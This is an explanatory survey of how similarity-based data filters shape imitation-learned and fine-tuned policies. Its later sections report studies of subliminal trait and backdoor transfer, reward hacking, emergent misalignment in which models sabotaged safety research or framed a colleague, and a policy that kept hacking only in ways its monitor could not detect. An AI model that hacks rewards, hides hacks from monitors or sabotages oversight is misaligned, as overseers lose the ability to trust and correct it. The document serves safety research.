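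The starting model also matters when filtering happens during training. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied a student model that learns from a teacher's scores of its answers. In one setting, the teacher gave its highest scores to the student's worst answers, and training collapsed. Masking the bad answers let the student recover, while a student that started from a cleaner model did not collapse.

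## What the filter throws away

Along with bad episodes, a similarity filter can remove strategies that no trusted person uses, recoveries from mistakes that experts rarely make, and situations or styles that the trusted set barely covers.

### Strategies that nobody demonstrated

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google, which owns AlphaGo's developer DeepMind, reported just after the match that there was a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the program's 37th move in the second game. The professional player Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a history of the project, explains that the program first learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself.

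Expert games are an obvious trusted set for Go. A filter that scored single moves by their likelihood under expert play would have put AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol near the bottom, at one in 10,000, even though it helped win the game. Recruiting better experts wouldn't fully solve this, because the best players also make unlikely moves. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same one in 10,000 chance, and it led to his only win of the match.

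Scoring whole games would penalise a single rare move less. Suppose a player makes 100 moves, each with a probability of 0.3 under expert play, so the average log-probability is −1.20. Replacing one of them with move 37 lowers the average only to −1.28, and the game would probably stay in the training data. A game with one disastrous move of the same rarity would probably stay in too.

Filtering by similarity to human play would probably have discarded AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which AlphaGo estimated a human would play once in 10,000 times. Quantilization has the same problem, since at q = 0.1 it can make a move at most ten times as likely as it is in human play, and so would have played move 37 at most once in 1,000 times. AlphaGo could safely depart from human play because its reward, winning the game, was exactly what its designers wanted. With a flawed proxy reward, a move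 that unusual could just as easily be a reward hack.

### Recoveries from mistakes

Experts rarely make mistakes, so their recordings rarely show how to recover from one. When a policy cloned from clean runs makes a small error, it ends up in a situation slightly different from any in its training data. It is more likely to make another error there and drift further away, which researchers call compounding error.

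Suppose a robot errs on 1% of its steps in a task of 100 steps. If it can correct every error immediately, it loses one step on average. If it can't recover from its first error, it loses that step and every step after it, about 37 on average. In a task of 200 steps, the average loss is two steps with recovery and about 114 without it.

Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Offline Behavioral Data Selection*, give the general bound. If ε_t is the policy's error at step t, measured in situations that the expert reaches, and each step is worth at most one point, then

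loss ≤ Σ (T − t) ε_t,

where T is the length of the task and t runs from 0 to T − 1. The factor T − t appears because an error at step t can spoil every step after it. If the error is the same size throughout, the sum is about εT²/2, so the possible loss grows with the square of the task's length.

A similarity filter can make compounding error worse. An episode in which the operator drops the nut, picks it up and finishes the job has more unusual moments than a clean run, so it tends to rank lower, even though it may be the only episode in the pool that shows how to pick up a dropped nut.

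Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DISCODEMO*, tested how much narrow training data can harm a robot's performance. They trained the same robot model on 3,000 successful simulated demonstrations from each of several sources. One source was a reinforcement-learning program that found a direct solution to each task and kept repeating it. Robots trained on its output were the fastest when they succeeded, but struggled to recover once they left the usual path. The researchers then gave the program an extra reward for succeeding in different ways. Robots trained on these more varied demonstrations succeeded in 62% of simulated trials and 78% of real ones, compared with 40% and 39% for the best rival source.

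More varied training data can also make a policy worse. In *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the paths a simulated arm took towards an object. For policies trained from scratch, success often rose with variety at first and then fell. Policies trained on narrow demonstrations failed when the starting position changed, while those trained on very varied ones blended incompatible approaches. For π0.5, a robot model with extensive earlier training, success at stacking cubes only fell as the paths became more varied. A filter that narrows the data could therefore improve such a model.

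Park and colleagues also used π0.5, and cube stacking was one of their tasks, yet variety helped. The difference may be that Luo and colleagues added random detours, which gave the model several ways to act in the same situation. The solutions in *DISCODEMO* covered more of the situations a robot might reach. In that study, success was more closely associated with coverage across the whole dataset than with the number of different paths from one starting point. If so, losing a second route to the same cube matters less than losing the only episodes that show a cube in an awkward position.

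### Quality against quantity

Keeping more episodes preserves more recoveries but lowers the average quality of the episodes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Offline Imitating Learning*, recorded the entire training history of an agent learning to control a simulated two-legged walker. They ranked about 2,000 episodes by reward and trained one policy to imitate each of the top 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%. All four policies were mediocre. The smallest selection contained too little good behaviour to prevent compounding error, and the larger ones contained more bad behaviour.

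Their alternative, COIL, starts with the episodes closest to what the policy already does and moves outward:

1. Calculate the probability that the current policy gives to each recorded action.
2. Score each episode by the highest probability that at least 95% of its actions reach. The remaining 5% allows for random exploration by whoever produced the episode.
3. Clone the few episodes with the highest scores, then remove them from the pool.
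4. Update a minimum reward from the episodes just used, and discard everything below it.
5. Repeat until the pool is empty.

This works because a policy needs fewer examples to imitate behaviour close to its own. In a test on a one-legged hopping robot, a single demonstration raised one policy's reward from 1,363 to 2,930, while a policy that started with random behaviour reached only 255. The demonstrator earned 3,622.

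The table gives average rewards when each pool was the full training history of an agent:

| Robot | Average episode in the pool | Cloning the whole pool | COIL | Fully trained agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 975 | 1,480 | 2,873 | 3,163 |
| Walker | 2,685 | 2,100 | 4,391 | 4,866 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,122 | 6,126 | 9,329 | 9,739 |

COIL is in effect a similarity filter with a moving reference, so it can reach behaviour far from where it began, but only the reward determines where it goes. In the traffic simulator, each round could favour cars that block the on-ramps slightly more than in the round before, until the policy reached the full hack without taking a large step. An engineer could prevent this by also limiting the total distance from the original trusted policy, but that limit would again exclude good strategies far from that policy.

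Lei and colleagues report that, on standard simulated robot tasks, a random 1% to 5% of the data was enough to train a policy that performed 90% as well as one trained on all of it. Image classifiers needed about 20%. This seems to make the dilemma less serious, because if cloning needs so little data, a strict filter might reduce performance very little.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. First, the researchers had replaced the recorded actions with those of a nearly expert policy, so even situations that came from clumsy behaviour were paired with good actions. This supplied the recoveries that clean expert recordings lack. Performance levelled off more slowly on the recordings made by experts, where situations were less varied. Second, the small samples were random, so they kept some of everything, including the unusual parts that a similarity filter removes first.

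Their other results show that a small training set can work well if it keeps its variety. With a budget of 1,024 situation-action pairs, choosing those with the highest reward did worse than choosing at random on all nine datasets. On one hopper dataset, choosing by reward scored 6.9 and choosing at random scored 50.0, where 100 is expert performance. The researchers' own method favours situations that are rare in the pool but valuable to an expert, and takes more of them from early in the task, where errors do the most harm. Averaged over several budgets, it scored 42.8, compared with 38.3 for random selection.

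### Rare situations and minority styles

Suppose a delivery robot's trusted episodes all come from dry days, and 2% of its training pool comes from snowy days. Episodes where the robot drives slowly and brakes early differ from the trusted ones, so a filter that keeps the 80% of episodes closest to the trusted set could remove every example of careful driving in snow. The average test result might hardly change, because snow is also rare in the test.

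With text, the losses can fall on particular groups of people. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, learned partly from web pages that a filter selected for resembling reference texts. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt that filter, a classifier of the same general kind as those that separate trusted robot episodes from a pool. Its positive examples came from Wikipedia, books and popular web articles, and its negative examples came from a general web crawl.

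"Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" reports the scores that a replica of GPT-3's quality filter gave to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest. The average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. All the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools, and the schools were not a random sample. But small differences in score can lead to large differences in what the filter keeps if many articles score near the threshold.

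The filter gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sources, so excluding these voices didn't bring greater accuracy. It also scored non-fiction higher than prize-winning poetry and drama. In opinion pieces, using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about five percentage points.

Later work found the problem in other filters too. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 mostly English collections of training text and found that African American Language made up as little as 0.007% of documents. Most of the automated language, toxicity and quality filters they tested were more likely to keep White Mainstream English. Fixing this would take better examples from other sources, not just keeping more of the existing text, because more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in one major collection may be inappropriate for a model to reproduce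 or may reinforce harmful stereotypes.

### Narrowing over repeated rounds

Many developers now train models on earlier models' output, so a filter may run several times on its own results. Suppose behaviour varies along one dimension and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The filter keeps everything within c standard deviations of the mean. The variance of what remains is

1 − 2cφ(c) / (2Φ(c) − 1),

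where φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c and Φ(c) is the share of the curve below c. For c = 1, this is 1 − 0.484/0.683, or 0.29, and its square root gives a new standard deviation of 0.54.

Now fit a new bell curve to the surviving episodes, generate a fresh pool from it and filter again. The result depends on whether the cutoff shrinks with the curve or stays where it was:

| Rounds of filtering | Spread if the cutoff is always one current standard deviation | Spread if the cutoff stays at one original standard deviation |
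| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.34 |

At the start, 32% of episodes lie more than one original standard deviation from the mean. After three rounds with the fixed cutoff, 1.7% of episodes in a new pool still lie that far from the mean. With the shrinking cutoff, about one in five billion do.

An engineer who keeps the closest 68% of every new pool is shrinking the cutoff each round, perhaps without realising it. Setting the cutoff once, on the original trusted episodes, narrows behaviour far more slowly. Adding original episodes back to the pool in every round would slow the narrowing further.

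Real models can also lose variety without a filter. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains that a model that repeatedly learns from a limited sample of its own output loses variety on average, because rare patterns are sometimes absent from the sample and then cannot return. A filter can speed up or slow down this loss.

In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) measured the effect over six rounds of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on its own writing. In each round, the model wrote 80 documents and was trained on 40 of them. One version of the experiment chose the 40 at random. Another chose those with the most varied phrasing, measured by how soon each stretch of text stops matching something earlier in the same document. After six rounds, the model trained on the varied documents used 42% more distinct three-word sequences and a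 30% larger vocabulary than the one trained on random documents. Its variety still declined, but more slowly.

A third version kept the documents in which the model was least certain of the next word. It had no significant effect on any of these measures, although it seems like a reasonable way to preserve rare text. According to Mitchell, it failed because the model's uncertainty depended mostly on how familiar a topic was, which led the filter to choose unfamiliar topics instead of varied writing.

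The experiment didn't include a filter that favours typical text, which would be the closest match to similarity filtering. But Mitchell cites earlier work in which filtering for acceptable grammar made the narrowing worse. Mitchell also cites a result showing that when an imperfect checker filters every round, the model converges on the checker's biases. In similarity filtering, the trusted set acts as the checker.

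Narrowing can reduce a model's ability as well as its range of styles. *R-Diverse* (2026) studied loops in which a model improves at maths by training on problems it generates itself. With an existing method, a small Qwen3 model's average maths score fell from 49.1 after three rounds to 42.9 after five. A version that penalised repeated problems and repeated skills kept improving and reached 52.6. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes a similar decline when a model learns from the majority vote among its own answers, which makes other correct solutions harder to recover. The paper's method keeps the majority vote but gives extra credit for novel reasoning among the answers that agree with the majority.

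### Remedies and what they cost in safety

One remedy is to let unfamiliar situations through, as Gandhi and colleagues do. This preserves recoveries and snowy days, but it also admits unchecked behaviour. Asking a trusted expert what to do in those situations is safer. Park and colleagues tried this with a trained program as the teacher. In one version, the teacher supplied actions for situations the robot had reached. In another, random noise pushed the teacher off course so that it had to recover. Both improved the robots, even those that had already learned from varied demonstrations. However, with a human teacher and a real machine, somebody has to spend time in dangerous situations.

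Quotas preserve variety by ranking episodes within groups, such as dry and snowy days, and keeping a share of each group. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 snowy episodes, of which 100 are bad, and the score doesn't separate good driving in snow from bad. A single threshold for the whole pool might keep 20 of them, including about two bad ones. A 50% quota would keep 500, including about 50 bad ones, so the robot would train on about 432 more good episodes and 48 more bad ones. The engineer can reduce the number of bad episodes by vetting a few snowy ones and using them to build a separate score for snow.

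Another option is to limit which actions are allowed instead of how often they occur. A rule that accepts any move with at least a one in 100,000 chance under expert play would have let AlphaGo play move 37 whenever that move looked best. But the same rule would also allow a disastrous action that trusted people take once in 10,000 times. A policy with a bad reward could then take that action every time, which a quantilizer would prevent.

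Engineers can also write the limits directly. Park and colleagues' safety filter accepted any successful episode, however unusual, that stayed within limits on things like unwanted contact and how far the container moved. When the task was to place a banana in a bowl, the filter cut unwanted contact from 21.3 to 8.1 newton-seconds (force multiplied by time). Adding a penalty for such contact during training cut it further, to 6.8. This combination preserves new strategies better than a similarity score does, but someone has to list the dangers in advance.

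Finally, people can review what the filter rejected. Gururangan and colleagues recommend examining what text filters exclude more closely, and even a random sample of rejects would show that the filter had removed every snowy day. Restoring episodes is riskier than counting them. In the earlier pool of 10,000, the lenient filter rejected 950 good episodes and 400 bad ones. If reviewers restored all the good ones but also wrongly approved 10% of the bad ones, the training data would contain 140 bad episodes instead of 100, and their share would rise from 1.16% to 1.45%.

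Reviewers can also share the trusted set's blind spots. Fan Hui says that move 37 "goes against all conventional teaching" and that no experienced human would have played it. A Go professional checking the rejected moves one at a time might well have rejected it too.

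## Harm that resembles trusted behaviour

A similarity filter can keep an episode that looks just like trusted behaviour but makes the policy worse, as well as reject a good move because it is unusual. The filter depends on the assumption that an episode similar to trusted ones teaches only what they teach, and experiments with language models have found several cases where this is false. A model can pick up a trait from data that show no sign of it, learn to cheat from honest answers, or become broadly harmful after training on one narrow fault.

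### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. A "student" model that trains on the output of a "teacher" model can acquire the teacher's traits, even if the output has nothing to do with them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love a certain animal, such as cats, and to think about it all the time.
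2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student sometimes names the teacher's favourite animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning and in up to 50.4% after training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher that favoured wolves. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models, and also when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. Their format check was fairly strict, removing 23% to 38% of the number data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

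If a teacher model whose favourite animal is the wolf writes the list "412, 533, 654", a reviewer can't detect that preference in the numbers. A similarity filter would probably miss it too, because the list looks much like one from a teacher with no favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same model as their teacher. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher got its trait through a small change Δ to the shared starting parameters. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each number in the output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's original change is

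Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore either moves towards the teacher or doesn't move, whatever the prompt is about. Choosing harmless prompts changes J but can't make the result negative. If the student starts from a different model, its J replaces one of the two in the formula, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem covers only one small step, and it doesn't predict which traits will become strong enough to notice.

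Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a more concrete mechanism. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its hidden representations in one main direction, and fine-tuning shifts the student's in a similar direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the effect nearly vanished. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

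Harmful traits can spread in the same way as a preference for an animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a tendency to hack in an agent task transferred, as did a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The effect was sensitive to the exact setup. Some evidence about repeated training, where each model learns from the previous one's output, is reassuring. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, seven traits generally faded or held steady over the rounds, and in the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

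### How dependable the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction a model receives before each conversation. One student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the test prompt called it Qwen.

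Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the effect doesn't depend on LoRA. They produced it by training all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a very small language model. They also tested whether teacher and student have to start from the same model. For each comparison, they trained control students on numbers from a model without the trait, then counted how many of the other students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did:

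| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting parameters and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

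Every row is well above chance, so transfer doesn't require a shared starting model. But sharing one makes a large difference, since most students with an unrelated teacher didn't exceed the controls, and those that did usually gained little. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

The gap between related and unrelated models was less clear when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In this method, the student writes a passage, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from the newer Qwen family. An episode filter is of little use here because the preference could come only from the teacher's probabilities. The student wrote the text, and the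 researchers had already screened it for bears.

### Correct answers reached for bad reasons

In subliminal learning, the data contain no readable trace of the trait. The 2025 post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* studied a case where the trace is readable, but outside the part people usually check.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the supplied test cases was wrong. A program can pass that test only by treating it as a special case, which counts as a hack, so an honest program fails it. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones and checked the results by hand, which caught two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed. They then fine-tuned the same model on the 146 remaining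 episodes, without the prompt that had encouraged hacking.

On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before. When the researchers kept the original prompt during training, hacking fell, so the honest answers alone did not cause the rise. The likely cause was the reasoning that came before the answers. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. It had learned to think about the tests without being asked to, and on new problems it sometimes acted on those thoughts.

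Subliminal learning may account for part of the rise in hacking by GPT-4o-mini, which was both teacher and student, but it can't easily explain all of it, because the same episodes also made GPT-4o hack more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less after the training. But for every model, leaving out the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it in. The evidence comes from one small coding dataset and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers say this effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

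A filter that compared only the finished programs with trusted programs would have had no basis for rejecting any of the 146 episodes. Comparing the reasoning as well might have caught some. One commenter on the post suggests treating everything a model writes under a bad prompt as contaminated, which requires engineers to record each episode's prompt.

Later studies also show that the prompt can change what an episode teaches. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to hack coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the general pattern by training Llama 3.3 70B on 103 problems with incorrect tests. When they added a line to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable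 in this case, the model still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to. A score that compared only the hacked programs could not distinguish training with that line from training without it.

This doesn't work for every model. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models and, according to Jose and Stastny, saw no measurable benefit from such prompts. Their models learned to hack consistently, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. One small Olmo model framed a human colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but its average over all the tests was 12.8%. GPT-OSS-120B showed little increase in misalignment when the training prompt described the hacks.

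An experiment also supports the earlier warning that a policy can adapt to a filter during reinforcement learning. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* filtered out every episode that a monitor flagged as a hack. The model kept hacking, but almost only in ways the monitor could not detect. Someone relying on the monitor's reports could have concluded that the filter had solved the problem.

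### Narrow faults that spread

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on answers that contained insecure code and did not warn the user about it. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

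The teaching example is difficult for a similarity filter because insecure code can be a good answer to a teacher and a harmful one to a customer. The score has to give enough weight to the request, or a trusted set that includes security lessons could give high scores to the harmful episodes.

*Follow the Gradient* tested whether insecure code can be detected from its gradients. Similarity to the model's own harmful outputs separated insecure from secure code with an AUROC of 0.604 in the Qwen test mentioned earlier and 0.865 in the same test with a Mistral model. Both tests used 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure examples, and the harmful outputs were unrelated to coding.

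Those figures came from models that had already trained on the insecure code. With the original models, the AUROC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, where guessing would give 0.5.

To see what this means for a filter, take the earlier pool of 10,000 episodes, of which 500 are bad, and set the threshold so that 10% of the good episodes go. If the scores of good and bad episodes follow bell curves of equal width, the results are roughly these:

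| Model that computes the gradients | AUROC | Bad episodes removed | Bad share afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Qwen | 0.552 | 14% | 4.8% |
| Qwen after training on insecure code | 0.604 | 18% | 4.6% |
| Original Mistral | 0.431 | 6% | 5.2% |
| Mistral after training on insecure code | 0.865 | 61% | 2.2% |

Only the misaligned Mistral model gives a useful filter, and even that filter leaves 195 bad episodes in the data. An engineer cleaning data before training wouldn't have such a model or the harmful answers it produces. The method is therefore better suited to use after training has produced a misaligned model, when the engineer can use that model to look for the data responsible.

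Gradient filters may still work for more direct harms. SafeTulu made several models harder to attack, even though it used gradients from an ordinary Qwen model. The researchers suggest that the link between insecure code and unrelated harmful answers is less direct, so it depends more on the particular model and its training.

Emergent misalignment also doesn't require insecure code. Jose and Stastny cite later work that found it after training on examples of reward hacking and even on aesthetic preferences, so a list of dangerous topics would not cover every source. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) and *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that harmful data can pass safety screening or take effect once mixed with clean data.

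### Using a different model family

If a shared starting model strengthens subliminal learning, an engineer can try to weaken it by taking training data from an unrelated model. Reasonable evidence supports this approach for plain text such as number lists. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different models through numbers, and when Tang and colleagues succeeded, the effects were usually small. Blank and colleagues found that the direction for a trait in an OLMo model made that model worse at predicting the numbers of a Qwen teacher with the same trait. This fits their explanation that the hidden signal is specific to each model, although they didn't train a student on data from another model family in that test.

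Using a different model family gives weaker protection when the training text is ordinary writing. Tang and colleagues cite two studies, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. An essay can express an attitude in many more ways than a list of numbers can. A different family also offers little protection against bad reasoning that anyone could read, as the GPT-4o result suggests, or against insecure code.

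This creates a conflict for developers who want to remove bad habits by training a fresh model on filtered outputs. Redwood Research points out that this method is cheapest when the fresh model is the one the strong model started from. That is also the case in which Cloud and colleagues' theorem applies.

### Rewriting the outputs

Rewriting might destroy a hidden signal while keeping the useful content. In a similar test, Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers, which sharply reduced transfer of the trait in GPT-4.1 nano. Transfer therefore seemed to depend on the order of the numbers or on which numbers went with which prompt.

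Tang and colleagues made a more drastic change. They replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw, weighted by how often each number came first in those lists. The new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In Pythia, a slight excess of certain numbers across 10,000 lists was enough to carry much of the preference. Nobody could see such an excess in a single episode, so a filter would have to compare the whole dataset with one from a similar model that lacks the trait.

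Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning also occurs when the teacher paraphrases existing text. An engineer who uses a model with a hidden fault to clean a dataset by rewriting it could therefore add the fault to every episode.

Several commenters on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* proposed removing the reasoning from the coding episodes or rewriting it to leave out mentions of passing tests. The researchers agreed that this experiment would be valuable but didn't report a result. Rewriting unsafe answers has worked for visible harm, as in GR-SAP, but it remains largely untested for the kinds of harm described here.

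### Scoring the effect on the model

Gradient scores work fairly well for finding training data that makes a model stop refusing harmful requests, but so far they work poorly for finding insecure code before training. They also need an example of the harm to compare with. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limitation in earlier defences against subliminal learning, which require someone to know which trait to look for.

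Egan and colleagues designed their own method, STIFLE, to find an unknown trait. A single teacher writes datasets for several tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset. They then look for a change that all the copies share. A hidden trait should appear to about the same degree in each copy, while useful skills should vary with the task.

Suppose four copies change by these amounts in two directions:

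| Direction | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden trait | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Useful skill | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The average change points mostly towards the skill. Dividing by the variance reverses this and picks out the trait. With many overlapping directions, the same step becomes

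û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters and S records how the changes vary and overlap between copies. The engineer can exaggerate the direction û until the model starts to show the trait in unrelated conversations, decide whether it is harmful, and then remove it.

In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, STIFLE recovered the teacher's favourite animals without any information about them, and removing the direction it found had almost no effect on task performance. STIFLE is the most promising defence against a trait nobody has thought of, but the tests covered only animal preferences and students that shared a base model with the teacher. STIFLE also returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait. Good habits, such as politeness, may be just as consistent as bad ones, so a person still has to interpret the result.

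The method would not help much with a few bad episodes from different sources, because it assumes that one teacher wrote everything. It also corrects the trained model rather than identifying which episodes to discard.

### Testing the trained model

A behavioural test can catch all three kinds of failure because it doesn't depend on how the harm got into the data. Researchers found subliminal learning, the rise in hacking and emergent misalignment through such tests, but they knew roughly what to look for. An engineer with a newly filtered dataset may not know what to test for.

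The system prompt used in a test can hide a trait completely. An engineer who tested Nief and colleagues' wolf-loving student only with the Qwen prompt would have seen wolves in 0.9% of answers, fewer than before training. Tests should use both the system prompt from the training data and the prompts that users will encounter. A backdoor is even harder to detect, because the tester has to happen to use the trigger.

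Some harm appears only after more training. In *Countdown-Code*, most of the original models showed little tendency to hack. Fine-tuning on the episodes that had passed the proxy-reward filter, about 1.2% of which were hacks, made the models hack much more during later reinforcement learning. A safety test between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could have missed most of the damage.

A model's stated views can be misleading too. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, hoping it could then learn to hack without becoming harmful in other ways. The model expressed this view in direct questions, debates and comments on its own work. After it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. An engineer who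 trains a filtered model further needs to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

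## Testing whether the filter helped

A filter has helped if the policy trained on the episodes it keeps behaves better. Counting the bad episodes it caught isn't enough to show this, because a filter can catch most of them and still discard the only recoveries in the pool, or miss the few episodes that do the most damage. In June 2026, Bedi published two audits that measured both detection and policy success.

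### Detecting bad episodes and improving the policy

The first audit used a simple simulator in which an arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. Bedi damaged 40% of the episodes in one of two ways. Small disturbances made the arm shake, take a detour or stop early. Wrong actions made the gripper open partway through the carry and drop the object. Bedi then ranked the episodes with seven scores, none of which used the labels. For each score, Bedi cloned a policy from 150 of the episodes that passed the filter and tested it 50 times, using three random seeds.

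| Score | AUROC, small disturbances | Success, small disturbances | AUROC, wrong actions | Success, wrong actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect filter | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.871 | not reported | 0.863 | 48.0% |
| Likeness to the average path | 0.528 | not reported | 0.762 | 37.3% |
| Outlier detection on actions | 0.968 | 71.3% | 0.543 | 35.3% |
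| Episode length | 0.625 | 56.7% | 0.500 | 38.7% |
| Smoothness | 0.478 | 70.0% | 0.244 | 27.3% |
| Variation in actions | 0.000 | 41.3% | 0.469 | 30.7% |
| Combined action features | 0.002 | 56.0% | 0.291 | 32.0% |
| No filter | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |

For wrong actions, filtering by nearest neighbours raised success from 36.0% to 48.0%. This closed 45% of the gap between no filter and a perfect filter, although Bedi describes it as a third. No other score clearly helped. Similarity to the average path detected the dropped objects fairly well, but the policy trained with that filter did barely better than one trained without a filter.

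A policy can also do well when its filter is a poor detector. Smoothness did no better than chance at detecting small disturbances, but the policy trained with that filter succeeded 70.0% of the time. This could be luck, because success varied widely between the three runs, and Bedi treats the success figures for small disturbances as only suggestive.

Bedi attributes the difference between the two kinds of damage to the way cloning averages over episodes. If the arm shakes left in one episode and right in another, the errors mostly cancel out. Opening the gripper during the carry is the same mistake every time, so more data doesn't remove it.

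This audit scored episodes by comparing them with the rest of the pool instead of a trusted set. Every policy also trained on 150 episodes, regardless of how many the filter had kept. This separates the effect of data quality from that of quantity, but it hides a drawback of strict filters, which normally leave less data to train on.

### The puzzle in the second audit

For the second audit, Bedi used LIBERO, a robot benchmark with more realistic physics. An arm had to carry a bowl to a plate. The pool held 80 episodes, of which 16 were sound and 64 showed the arm dropping the bowl. Each filter kept the 60 highest-scoring episodes. This time, several scores used clean episodes as their reference, which made them more like the filters described in earlier sections.

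| Score | AUROC | Success | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect filter (16 sound episodes) | – | 93.3% | 0.0 |
| Smoothness and gripper timing combined | 0.761 | 91.1% | 1.6 |
| Likeness to the average clean path | 0.638 | 90.0% | 0.0 |
| Low variation in actions | 0.280 | 77.8% | 12.6 |
| Smoothness | 0.447 | 63.3% | 30.7 |
| Distance to nearest clean neighbours | 0.712 | 58.9% | 41.7 |
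| Gripper timing | 0.804 | 13.3% | 16.6 |
| Outlier detection on actions | 0.440 | 3.3% | 0.0 |
| No filter | – | 3.3% | 0.0 |

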